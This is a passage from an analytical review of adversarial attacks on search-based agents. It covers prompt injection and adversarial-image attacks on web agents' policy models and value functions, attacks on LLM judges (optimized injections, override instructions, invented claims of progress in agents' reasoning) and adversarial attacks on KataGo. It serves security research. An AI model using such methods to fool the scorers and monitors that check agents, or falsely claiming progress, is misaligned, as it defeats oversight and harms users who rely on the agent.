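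To examine individual selection stages, the study completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the correct answer. A stage failed if valid candidates were available but the verifier selected none of them. One analysis varied the number of candidates at the first stage, with a pool of 256. Another followed every stage of a search with 64 candidates and eight places, a configuration that hurt performance across benchmarks and models. It also examined how failures relate to the scarcity of valid candidates.

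This test is demanding because valid candidates are scarce. If three of 64 candidates are valid, choosing eight at random misses all three about two thirds of the time, so a verifier has to be much better than chance to retain a valid candidate through several stages. Each partial solution is also completed only a limited number of times, so a valid candidate that rarely leads to the right answer may be counted as invalid.

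The result applies to a tree more directly than bandit theory does, because the scores decide which branches survive. With eight places, however, an attacker only has to beat the eighth-highest score to get a bad candidate into the search. The search fails by the study's criterion only if the attacker pushes out every valid candidate, which usually takes several false scores or an error that many candidates share. A candidate that gets in with a modest error can still win later if its descendants inherit the error.

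Search can help even when the scorer is imperfect. On the full set of 910 VisualWebArena tasks, Koh and colleagues' search raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 18.9% to 26.4%, and that of an agent based on the weaker Llama-3-70B from 7.6% to 16.7%. Larger search trees improved the results further. These findings don't contradict the study of mathematical reasoning, because the tasks are very different and the searches in the main experiments scored at most 20 pages, far fewer than that study's 64 or 256 candidates. In Koh and colleagues' comparison of value functions, search with even the weakest scorer did better than no search, though none of the pages contained anything written to mislead the scorer.

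## Attacks on web agents through the content their value function reads

Wu and colleagues tested the search agent of Koh and colleagues by letting an attacker add misleading content to one picture in one listing, then counting how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. Without search, it did so in 31% of trials. With search, it did so in 38% of trials when both the policy model and the value function read the misleading content, and in 8% when only the value function read it. These appear to be the only published measurements of an attack on a web agent's value function during a search.

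### The 200 tasks

Wu and colleagues built each task from an ordinary VisualWebArena task, using only those that the best agent from the VisualWebArena paper completed. For each one, they randomly picked one image or piece of text that the agent had seen during its run. This trigger is the only thing the attacker may change. They then used a set of templates to write an attacker goal with success criteria that differ from the user's, and wrote a program that checks at the end of the run whether the agent has met that goal.

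Some goals require only a false statement, such as a wrong mileage for a used car or a wrong email address for a seller. Others require the agent to add an item to the wish list, upvote a post, leave a comment in a particular tone, or offer a seller a higher price when the user asked it to offer a lower one. A few require the agent to avoid an item or tell the user it is no longer available. The checking program examines data such as the contents of the cart, the final web address, the text in a form, and the agent's answer.

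The agent starts each run on the page that contains the trigger, not on the homepage. Wu and colleagues chose this because an attack the agent never sees doesn't test its robustness. Every ASR here is therefore the success rate once the agent has reached the attacker's content. A seller on a real site would also have to get the agent to the listing.

Restricting the tasks to ones that an agent could solve probably raises the rate as well. Across the models and settings Wu and colleagues tested, agents that did better on the users' tasks also tended to fall for more attacks. This is to be expected, since an agent that has trouble adding items to a cart will often fail to add the one an attacker wants.

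### Three ways to plant false content

The simplest attack adds text to the listing, either a false claim about the item or an instruction for the agent. Wu and colleagues chose the wording that worked best against GPT-4V, an older model, and also used it against GPT-4o. With GPT-4o as the policy model and no search, the attack succeeded in 40% of trials. All the users' tasks require looking at the screenshot, so in many of these trials the planted text overrode what the model could see.

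An attacker who can change only a picture has to get the text in some other way. If the agent uses a captioner whose parameters are public, the attacker can look for a small change $\delta$ to the picture $x$ that makes the captioner likely to produce a chosen text $z$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \log \pi_{\text{comp}}(z \mid x+\delta), \qquad \epsilon = 16/256$$

Here $\pi_{\text{comp}}$ is the probability the captioner assigns to the text, and the condition under the maximum is the limit on pixel changes described earlier. The attacker solves this with projected gradient descent, repeatedly computing how a slight change in each pixel would affect the probability of $z$, moving all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and bringing any pixel that has exceeded the limit back to it. The captioner then outputs the attacker's text, though the photograph looks unchanged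 to a person. The text needn't resemble a caption and can be a whole paragraph of instructions.

Under this attack, 92% of captions contained the attacker's text, but the agent reached the attacker's goal in only 31% of trials. GPT-4o therefore did not act on roughly two thirds of the false captions it received. When Wu and colleagues made the same attack on an agent with GPT-4V, it succeeded in 67% of trials.

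If the attacker knows the parameters of no component at all, the remaining option is to attack public models and hope that the result transfers. Wu and colleagues used four versions of CLIP, a model that maps pictures and texts into a common space in which a picture lies close to a text that describes it. The attacker looks for the change that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big[\cos\big(E_x^{(i)}(x+\delta),\,E_y^{(i)}(z)\big)-\cos\big(E_x^{(i)}(x+\delta),\,E_y^{(i)}(z^-)\big)\Big]$$

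within the same pixel limit. For each CLIP model $i$, $E_x^{(i)}$ turns the picture into a point in that common space and $E_y^{(i)}$ does the same for a text, while the cosine measures how closely the two align. The sum rewards a picture that looks to all four models like the false description $z$ and unlike $z^-$, which usually describes what the picture really shows.

The full attack got GPT-4V to write a caption equivalent to the false description for 71% of pictures. This fell to 46% without the second text, and to between 9% and 31% with any single CLIP model in place of the four. Wu and colleagues also had to compute the change to the picture at a resolution of 180 pixels. The attack transferred less well at higher resolutions, which they suggest is because it fitted the quirks of the CLIP models too closely.

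The results for GPT-4o without search were as follows.

| What the attacker changes | How the policy model gets the content | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the listing | Reads it directly | 40% |
| Picture, computed for a known captioner | Reads the captioner's output | 31% |
| Picture, computed for CLIP | Reads captions that GPT-4o wrote itself | 19% |
| Picture, computed for CLIP | Sees only the screenshot | 10% |

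The last row is the most relevant to Koh and colleagues' original value function, which relies on screenshots without captions. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues put one altered picture and three unaltered ones on a blank page and asked a model to pick the first picture that matched the false description. With a small picture on a large page, the attack worked 29% of the time, or 13% when the page also had text describing the originals. With a large picture on a small page, the rates were 55% and 38%. A value function may therefore be easier to fool when given phone screens than desktop pages, but Wu and colleagues tested this attack only on models that choose or describe pictures, not on any that score states.

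### What search added

The search experiments used GPT-4o with the captioner attack. The search tree had a branching factor of 3 and a depth of 1, so at each step the policy model proposed three distinct actions, the agent tried each one, and the value function scored the results.

Wu and colleagues attacked components selectively by giving each "attacked" component the false caption and each "unattacked" one a true caption of the same picture. The value function in these runs therefore read captions, unlike the one Koh and colleagues built. An attacker who used this method against the original agent could mislead its value function only through the altered pixels in the screenshot, which were optimized for a different model.

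| Policy model reads | Value function reads | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| False caption | (no search) | 31% |
| False caption | True caption | 26% |
| False caption | False caption | 38% |
| True caption | False caption | 8% |

When the value function reads a true caption, it can filter out some harmful actions. The misled policy model still proposes them, but some of its three proposals are harmless, and these usually score higher because they fit the user's request better. This filtering stops only about one in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It can't help when all three proposals serve the attacker, which may be common when the policy model acts on the false caption. Koh and colleagues' results suggest that a search this small corrects few mistakes in general. In their tests without an attacker, three proposals at depth 1 raised the success rate from 24.5% to 26.0%, or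 three more tasks out of 200. Five proposals at the same depth raised it to 32.0%.

When the policy model and the value function both read the false caption, the agent is more likely to take a harmful action with search than without it. In some tasks, the policy model's first choice would have been harmless despite the false caption. Search requires the model to propose three different actions, so a harmful one is more likely to be among them, and the misled value function may rank it highest.

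The increase is smaller than it could have been. As a rough estimate, if each task is a single decision and the policy model has the same 31% chance of proposing the harmful action on each of three independent draws, at least one harmful proposal would appear in 67% of tasks. A value function that always scored the harmful action highest would then produce an ASR of 67%, but the measured ASR is 38%. Either the harmful proposals come mostly from the same tasks, where the policy model would have followed the caption anyway, or the misled value function often scores a harmless action higher. I expect some of both, given how often GPT-4o ignored the false caption when choosing actions, but Wu and colleagues do not separate the two.

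When only the value function reads the false caption, the attack depends on the policy model happening to include the harmful action among its three proposals. The policy model gets accurate input, so the attack does not make it more likely to propose that action. Wu and colleagues sum this up as "the more the agent explores, the more it can be exploited". The policy model probably proposes the harmful action far more often for some attack goals than for others. An agent looking for a motorcycle may well consider clicking on the attacker's motorcycle, but it will hardly ever consider posting a compliment under it. Wu and colleagues do not break the 8% down by goal, so this remains a guess.

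The measured effect of the false scores depends on which agents are compared. For deciding whether to add search to an agent, the relevant comparison is 31% with 38%, a rise of seven points. The value function's own contribution is the twelve-point difference between the two search agents with a misled policy model, at 26% and 38%. The 8% shows that false scores can cause harm by themselves, but few real attackers would mislead only the value function, because it and the policy model normally look at the same page.

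The same pattern appears in the reflexion agent, which has no search tree. Its evaluator reads a finished attempt and either accepts it or writes a critique for a second try. Misleading the policy model without attacking the evaluator gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 25%, misleading both gave 36%, and misleading only the evaluator gave 8%.

### How far these numbers reach

In the search experiments, the agent chose among three scored actions at each step of the task. The search tree had only one level, so a false score could not steer the search toward the seller's other pages and away from honest listings, and evidence from deeper in the tree could not correct the score. The results therefore support the claim that a false value estimate can change the chosen action, but they provide little evidence on whether a deep search would magnify or reduce the error.

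Wu and colleagues do not state in their text how many of the 200 tasks the search runs covered. If they covered all of them, the rise from 31% to 38% is only 14 tasks, which could be due to chance. They also do not report the ASR without any attack, which matters most for the 8% result. An agent could meet some of the attacker's goals by accident. For example, an agent that buys nothing meets the goal of not selecting the attacker's item. Such accidents should be rare because a capable agent had already solved these tasks, but if they happened in even 3% of runs, they would account for more than a third of the 8%.

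Other features of the experiments probably make the attack look weaker than it could be. The example texts that Wu and colleagues print either misdescribe the item or direct the agent's behaviour. None is written for a model that judges whether a task has succeeded, though an attacker who knew the agent used such a model could write text for it. Wu and colleagues describe their attacks as well-engineered versions of existing methods that give only a lower bound on the risk.

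The models are also old. The study appeared at ICLR in 2025, but its version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024. The rate can vary widely between models (67% for GPT-4V and 31% for GPT-4o under the same attack), so the absolute figures are a poor guide to current agents. The mechanism depends less on the particular model, because it needs only a policy model that sometimes proposes the harmful action and a value function that the page's content sometimes misleads.

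### Exploring actions that cannot be undone

Koh and colleagues' agent tries each candidate action on the website itself, whereas a chess program can try a losing move in its search tree without affecting the real board. The agent then resets and replays earlier actions to reach another branch. In the main configuration, one search can score 20 pages and try five actions from each page except the last, so it may carry out as many as 95 candidate actions before it commits to a path, not counting replays.

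This is harmless when the actions are clicks on links and filters, but Koh and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't for destructive actions, which they define as those that irreversibly change the site, such as placing an order. They propose a classifier that would recognize such actions and stop the search from expanding them, and hand-written rules for pages that should be off limits. They also suggest that the value function could enforce the constraint.

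When an agent searches on a live site, a harmful action that cannot be undone does its damage as soon as the search tries it, whatever score it gets afterwards. The attacker then only needs to get the action proposed, because even a perfectly accurate value function scores it too late to prevent the harm. In the earlier example, an action with a 5% chance of being proposed on each draw had a 23% chance of appearing among five independent draws, so it would be carried out 23% of the time without any attack on the value function. Replaying actions to return to a page could make the damage worse. If the path to a promising page includes posting a comment, an agent that returns to that page several times may post the comment several times.

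Wu and colleagues do not say whether a reset restores the site's database or only the browser, so the effect on their figures is unclear. Their programs check the site after the agent has finished. If a reset also restores the database, the check misses harmful actions that the search tried and abandoned. If it restores only the browser, some counted successes may be side effects of exploration rather than actions the search chose.

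To enforce safety through the value function, as proposed, it would have to judge actions before the agent takes them. In Koh and colleagues' algorithm, it scores a page only after the agent has reached it. If the same prompted model both ranks the options and vetoes dangerous ones, content that misleads it could distort the ranking and also keep it from vetoing a dangerous action.

In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) build a search agent that takes irreversible actions into account. They compare it with five earlier tree-search web agents, including Koh and colleagues', and find that none of the five handles destructive actions. Their agent scores candidate actions before it carries them out and puts off the potentially destructive ones. It treats clicking a button or pressing Enter as potentially destructive unless the button's label suggests something like searching or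 going back, and it treats links as safe. After each action, the agent checks the network traffic. A request that only fetches data confirms that the action was safe, and one that sends or deletes data marks it as destructive. After a destructive action, the agent discards all the earlier pages in its tree and starts a new search from the current page, because the old pages may no longer match the site.

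This makes premature purchases less likely, but it also gives the value estimates more influence over what the agent does. Koh and colleagues' search scores an action after taking it, whereas here the score helps decide whether an irreversible action happens at all. When the queue is full, the agent keeps only the highest-scoring destructive action. If a seller managed to inflate the score for buying their own item, the agent could drop the purchase the user wanted. The rule for links would also miss data changes triggered by an ordinary link. Both weaknesses are inferences from the design, which Dihan and colleagues intended to make search reliable on ordinary tasks. Their agent reached a success rate of 54.6% on the WebArena benchmark with GPT-4o.

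An agent can also avoid side effects by predicting the result of an action instead of taking it. Koh and colleagues suggested training a world model, a model that predicts what the environment will do, for this. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes such an agent. For each candidate action, a world model describes the page that would follow, and a judge model scores the description as 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. The agent uses the scores and explanations to revise its candidates before acting on the site.

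Koh and colleagues used the same scale but averaged 20 judgments per page. If an agent relies on a single judgment per action, an attacker has to change only that one. The attacker's content also has a less direct route to the judge. The world model reads it on the current page, and the judge scores only the world model's prediction. A false claim repeated in the prediction would reach the judge in the world model's wording, with nothing to show that it came from a seller.

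*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) examines the security of world models in agents. In one example, a world model assumes that an environment variable points to the agent's code repository, as it normally does on GitHub's automated build service. The variable doesn't exist on the real machine, and the contents of a system directory are lost. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026), a paper on the safety of web world models, singles out this study for treating misleading predictions as an attack surface, since most research in the area studies how accurate or useful the predictions are. An agent that plans with a world model thus avoids real side effects during planning but risks acting on a wrong prediction.

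### Attacks since 2024

Researchers have continued to build web agents that choose actions by score. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) introduced a process reward model for web navigation that assesses each step against a checklist. Using it to guide the search raised the success rate on WebArena-lite, a smaller version of WebArena, from 23.64% to 34.55%. No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have attacked the value function of such an agent during search. The later attacks target either web agents as a whole or language models used as judges.

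Attacks on whole agents have become automated. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes a system that follows an agent's run, ranks page elements by how effective planted text would be there, writes the text, and revises it based on what the agent does. The system found 44 distinct attacks across four web applications, including three that crossed from one application to another.

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) measured how much this kind of adaptation helps an attacker. It tested eight agents, which used VisualWebArena's basic agent design, on nine simulated websites. The attacker first tries a broad range of attacks, then has a language model produce variations of those that nearly worked. It learns how far each attempt got but never sees the agent's parameters or private reasoning. Adaptation raised the average ASR from 15.2% to 20.4%, and the adaptive attacks also reduced the share of user tasks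 completed from 61.9% to 44.4%.

These rates are lower than Wu and colleagues' 31%, but that doesn't show that agents have become safer, because the sites and the attackers' goals differ and some of the attacks add text to the user's own instruction, which a seller cannot do. The gain from adaptation is more informative. It suggests that Wu and colleagues' attacker, who chooses a text and a picture beforehand, would probably do better if able to revise both after watching several runs, against a value function as well as a policy model. Huang and colleagues also record whether a harmful effect appeared during a run and was gone by the end. A search agent that tries a harmful action and then backtracks could produce this pattern, so their method would suit the missing experiment.

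The other line of work attacks prompted judges, which resemble Koh and colleagues' value function more closely than a policy model does. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites success rates between 89% and 99% for injected text optimized against the judge. In another study it covers, an attack that refined its text by trial and error succeeded 73.8% of the time against a small open model, and a plain instruction to override the judge's task worked better than a more elaborate attack on every model tested. The survey also reports that the wording of the judge's prompt alone can shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so the value function's prompt may affect its security as much as the choice of model does.

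Many of these judges compare answers, while Koh and colleagues' value function scores one page at a time. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) defines the attack for a judge that reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. The attacker adds text to one answer and succeeds if the verdict changes as intended. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes JudgeDeceiver, which applies this attack to a judge with any number of candidates. It optimizes a sentence to make the judge choose the attacker's answer, using stand-ins for the rival answers. It also keeps the sentence natural enough to get past filters that look for improbable text.

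When all the candidates share one prompt, the planted sentence can also affect how the judge evaluates the others. Koh and colleagues' search scores each page separately, so a seller's text can raise only the scores of pages on which it appears, and those scores must still exceed the scores of honest listings. The published success rates for comparative judges therefore probably overstate what a seller could achieve against this search. They apply more directly to an agent that shows a judge all its candidate actions at once and asks for the best.

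The agent's own writing can also mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning in 800 records of web-agent runs and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Invented claims of progress raised the rate at which GPT-4o accepted failed runs by 20 to 30 percentage points. The study involved no search and no attacker on the page, but its finding makes it more plausible that a misled policy model could pass a false claim on to the value function. The policy model has fewer ways to do this in Koh and colleagues' agent, because the value prompt leaves out the reasoning.

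*ActGuard* (2026) tested a judge that was harder to sway, a verifier that checks an agent's actions for signs of injected instructions before they run. Adding text that told the verifier to label the content harmless caused no systematic loss of security or usefulness with any of three underlying models. The verifier has a narrower job than a value function, because it looks for planted instructions and can treat an order to ignore them as further evidence. A value function has to trust most of what a page says to judge progress, and a false price or colour contains no instruction to detect. The test also used a direct command rather than text repeatedly optimized against the verifier, so it does not show how the verifier would fare against the stronger attacks on judges.

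## Attacks on Go programs that search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Either player may pass instead of placing a stone. The game ends after two passes in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

The web agent that Wu and colleagues attacked looked one action ahead and compared three scores. Researchers have attacked the Go program KataGo at settings from 1 visit per move, which amounts to no search, up to 10 million, so Go provides much better evidence of how attacks fare as search increases. One group altered positions from recorded games, and another trained an opponent that beats KataGo using only legal moves.

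### Stones that should not matter

Lan and colleagues take a position from a recorded game, represent it as the list of moves that produced it, and append two more actions. In the one-stone attack, one action is a pass, so the board gains one stone and the same player is still to move. In the two-stone attack, the board gains one black stone and one white stone.

Most extra stones would change the game, so the added ones have to be meaningless in a sense that a program can check. The check relies on the examiner, here KataGo's 40-block network. Let $F(s,a)$ be the position after the attacker adds stone $a$ and the turn goes back to the player who was due to move. The stone is meaningless if

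$$|V(s) - V(F(s,a))| \le \eta_{\text{eq}}, \qquad \eta_{\text{eq}} = 0.1$$

where $V$ is the examiner's estimate of the winning probability. The position with all the added stones, $s'$, must also stay within 0.1 of the original. In addition, each stone must lie in an area that already belongs fairly securely to one side, because people recognise such stones as wasted more quickly.

The examiner's own network may misjudge the altered board, so Lan and colleagues give it a hint. They make it consider $a^*_s$, the move it preferred on the original board, and they use the higher of two values:

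$$\max\big(V(s'),\; 1 - V(\mathcal{T}(s', a^*_s))\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(s', a^*_s)$ is the altered position after that move. The opponent is to move there, hence the subtraction.

The success conditions are those given earlier for value and policy attacks. A program counts as right about the original position if it is within 0.15 of the examiner, and as wrong about the altered one if it is off by at least 0.5, or 0.7 in a stricter test. When the attacked program searches, $v$ is the value its search returns for the position, not the network's raw output. A policy attack also requires that the original move still be good on the altered board and that the new move be bad on the original board too, so a person who compares the two boards can usually see the mistake.

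Finding such positions by brute force would take too long, because an average game yields about 600,000 altered positions and the examiner needs 800 simulations for each. Lan and colleagues avoid most of this work in two ways. First, they go through the game backwards. If a stone would gain something in a late position, it would usually have gained something one move earlier too, when less of the board was settled. So once the attack finds that a stone is meaningful, it can skip that stone in all earlier positions.

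Second, they use an inequality to discard candidates before the examiner sees them. A successful value attack needs $|v(s') - V(s')| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}}$ and $|V(s) - V(s')| \le \eta_{\text{eq}}$. Together these imply

$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}} - \eta_{\text{eq}}$$

With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.4. If the examiner gives the original position 0.9, the candidate is worth pursuing only if the program under attack gives the altered position 0.5 or less. This test needs only the examiner's value for the original position, which the attack has already computed, and it discards more than 99% of the candidates. In the policy attack on KataGo without search, for example, the examiner evaluated an average of 666 positions per game, and the attack required about 1/155 as much work as a brute-force search.

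The attack succeeds on a game if it finds at least one altered board, anywhere in the game record, on which KataGo fails. A success rate of 58% therefore means that 58% of games contain at least one such board among several hundred thousand candidates, not that KataGo fails on 58% of altered boards.

### How the altered positions fare against search

Lan and colleagues tested KataGo with search on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games and counted KataGo as wrong when its error was at least 0.5.

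| Simulations | Value attack, one stone | Value attack, two stones | Policy attack, one stone | Policy attack, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

The sample is only 19 games. The two-stone figures at 50 simulations are 11 and 13 games, and the true rate for the value attack could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four fifths. The drop from 25 simulations to 50 is large enough to take seriously, especially for the one-stone policy attack, which falls from 15 games to 4. The attacker's search also grows quickly with the number of simulations. For the value attack, the examiner evaluated an average of 41 positions per game at 1 simulation and about 43,000 at 50.

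Lan and colleagues say in their abstract that two stones make KataGo with 50 simulations play a losing move in 58% of the games, but their table lists 68% for losing moves and 58% for false value estimates. The introduction mentions success rates "over 58%" against search, and the abstract probably gives the lower figure for the wrong attack. The later preprint has the same abstract and table.

A little search seems to make the one-stone policy attack easier, since it succeeds on 16 games at 1 simulation and on all 19 at 5. Lan and colleagues conclude that a small search cannot recover from the network's bad outputs. False value estimates may also contribute. At 1 simulation, the program plays the move with the highest prior, regardless of its value estimates. At 5, the value estimates also affect the choice, so an altered board can cause a bad move through a false value even where the priors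 are sound. A difference of three games is weak evidence for this, but it agrees with what Wu and colleagues found when a misled value function was added to a misled policy model.

A Go program's playing strength is a poor guide to how easily an attack can mislead its value network. When Lan and colleagues attacked the networks of four Go programs running without search, stronger programs were generally more resistant to policy attacks, and KataGo was the most resistant. Against value attacks, KataGo ranked third, behind Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, although it beats Leela Zero in more than 99% of games when both use 800 simulations.

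Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples, drawn at random from all the experiments. They quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of cases, and in the rest after longer thought and discussion. They confirmed every mistake made by a program without search, but only 70% of those made by programs that searched, because looking ahead tends to prevent obvious mistakes and leave subtler ones. The examiner's evaluation is the only evidence for the other 30%. If the 70% rate applies at 50 simulations, about 9 of the 19 games contain a losing move that an amateur could identify.

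*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* objects to this set-up on two grounds. First, a Go network's input includes recent moves as well as the current board, so the altered record implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move itself. Second, an attacker who can play moves for KataGo could simply make it resign. The first objection is consistent with Lan and colleagues' finding that many of their policy attacks work because the network relies heavily on the last move. In their main KataGo example, the network gave the right answer again, even without search, when the record also showed an ordinary white move nearby as the most recent one. They built an averaging defence on this. They also acknowledge that they cannot steer a game towards the positions they find. Their results are best read as a test of how well KataGo's estimates generalise, rather than as a way to beat it.

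### Training an opponent against KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attacker who controls one player and can win only by placing stones or passing. He can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its weights, so his access is between white-box and black-box.

The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and trains only on its own turns so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. This method is called victim-play. The adversary's network starts from random weights and has 6 blocks, compared with the victim's 40. It would lose every game to a strong opponent at first, so training begins against early, weak versions of KataGo and moves to stronger ones when the adversary's win rate passes a threshold. Later stages also raise the victim's search budget.

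The adversary also searches, using a variant of MCTS. Ordinary MCTS assumes that the opponent will choose the replies that look best to the program's own network. Adversarial MCTS picks the adversary's moves by the PUCT rule but draws the victim's moves from the victim's policy network. It can therefore give a high value to a trap that ordinary search would reject because any competent player would avoid it, provided that KataGo's network tends to choose the moves that lead into it.

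This forecast is exact only for a victim that plays without search. A more accurate variant runs KataGo's full search at every victim turn in the adversary's tree, which multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits. The researchers used the forecast without victim search for their main results, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

### The argument over the scoring rule

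The first adversary the method produced secured one corner, let KataGo take most of the rest of the board, and left a few stray stones inside KataGo's area. It then got KataGo to pass and passed in turn, which ended the game with a win for the adversary. Wang (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported that it won more than 99% of its games when KataGo played without search.

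The win depends on how the game is scored at that moment. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a rule set for computer Go, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches that player's stones alone. The adversary's corner counts, but the stray stones keep most of KataGo's much larger area from counting. Human players would agree that those stones are dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. Lan and colleagues object that the players should capture the dead stones before Tromp-Taylor scoring, and that the adversary still loses under a realistic judgment.

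*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* replies that KataGo's training used variants of these rules more often than any other setting, that the network receives the rules as part of its input, and that the options that make KataGo play more like a human were off. KataGo therefore lost the game it had trained to play. The objection is partly right, since nobody could win an ordinary game of Go this way, but KataGo's estimate was badly wrong under the rules in force. In each of 250 games without search, KataGo's value network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its final move, but KataGo won only 3 of them. It predicted a win by about 135 points on average when it was one move away from losing by 86.

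The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 test games against this patched version. The researchers trained a second adversary the same way against the patched version, and it wins by capturing a large group of stones. Captured stones are removed under any scoring rule, so the objection to the first adversary's wins doesn't apply to the second's. The researchers checked that none of the second adversary's wins came from the passing trick. It also beats unpatched KataGo.

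### The cyclic attack

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a group that loops around and connects to itself, then surrounds the loop and captures it. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. It put its winning chances above 90% before move 10, which was reasonable because the adversary had opened with poor moves. At move 20 the adversary began a small group in one corner that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo's stones closed around it and formed the loop. From move 74 the adversary built a second ring outside KataGo's, over more than 100 moves. KataGo's stones could not be saved after move 189, but a simple move at any time before then would have saved them. The expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one.

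The adversary plays badly in every other respect. A novice on the team beat it, and it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on the Go server KGS. It did much better against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

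The attack won 100% of games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. A search of 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The last two rows are less certain than the first two. They come from only 50 games each, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be. To finish those games in a reasonable time, the researchers also ran the search on many threads in parallel, up to 1,024 at 10 million visits, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on a single thread.

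According to the same paper, Timbers and colleagues found a similar decline when they used a related method to train an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The copy's strength is uncertain, with estimates ranging from the level of a top-300 human player to slightly superhuman.

### How far the value estimate is to blame

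The 100% in the first row of the table is not evidence of a value attack, because KataGo without search plays from its priors alone. A blind spot in its value estimates could have contributed only by affecting those priors during training.

During most of a typical game that KataGo loses to the adversary, its estimated chance of winning is above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the loop of KataGo's stones. In games that the adversary won against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the average error of these estimates stayed well above the self-play level until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

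Some of that confidence is justified. In the game described above, KataGo could have won with correct play until move 189. Up to then, an estimate of 99% is right about the position and wrong only as a prediction of how the two players will continue. Once the loop cannot be saved, the estimate is wrong about the position too, but the capture can follow soon after. The researchers examined 25 lost games at a low search budget and 25 at 10 million visits, and found that the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it at the low budget and 8.4 moves after at the high one. The interval can also be much longer. In one game that a human won with the same strategy, a program based on KataGo could no longer save its loop by move 189 but resigned only at move 237, after the capture.

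KataGo makes the losing mistake before this stretch begins, at the last position where it can still save the loop. Its search rates a move elsewhere at least as highly as the move that saves the loop. The high estimate would do no harm at that position if the saving move scored higher than the rest.

The researchers also looked inside the network. They took positions with a loop and changed one or two stones to break it, without changing the best move, who was ahead or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo's network, without search, evaluate the two positions very differently. In the network's 26th layer, two or three of the 256 channels respond differently across the whole board. The same channels stand out in a hand-made position, in a position from a real game and, more weakly, when the loop is safe. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared two positions in which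 the loop was already broken. A later version of KataGo, trained on such positions, also differs from the older one in these channels.

This is good evidence that KataGo's network treats loops as special when they are not. The reason is less clear. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggests that programs like it struggle to judge such groups because they are normally very rare. Lan and colleagues mention an older, similar weakness with very long chains of stones and attribute it to these networks processing the board locally. The study of activations cannot settle the question because the researchers observed the channels without altering them. They also say that the error may originate in an earlier layer.

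It also can't show how much of the failure comes from the value estimates and how much from the policy, since layer 26 feeds both. Wu and colleagues separated the two in a web agent, but nobody seems to have done so in Go. One way would be to run KataGo's search with corrected value estimates and unchanged policy priors.

After a million visits, an error in a single estimate would have almost no weight. For the search to keep giving KataGo a high chance of winning, the value function must overrate its chances in most of the positions searched, or the search must rarely reach the positions that would correct the error. Both are likely, since every position in the tree contains the same loop until the adversary captures it. This is therefore the clearest published case of a false value persisting through a large search, even if bad priors contribute.

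### Other programs and human players

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also reports that the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained against. Both were searching at superhuman levels. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never win a game against such programs. The adversary was also handicapped because its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, so it repeatedly mispredicted its opponents' moves.

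People use the strategy more successfully than the adversary does. The Go expert on the team learned it by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games on KGS against the strongest program available there, a version of KataGo run by someone unconnected with the research. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. He needed neither access to the victim's network nor a computer during the game. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. A person can presumably adjust when a program replies unexpectedly, which would explain why the strategy transfers better when people use it.

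An early version of KataGo was harder for the fully trained adversary to beat than later versions, though it doesn't seem to have judged the loops any better. The expert's explanation, based on an earlier stage of the adversary's training, is that this weak version often makes unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happen to save the group.

### Why more search helps and does not suffice

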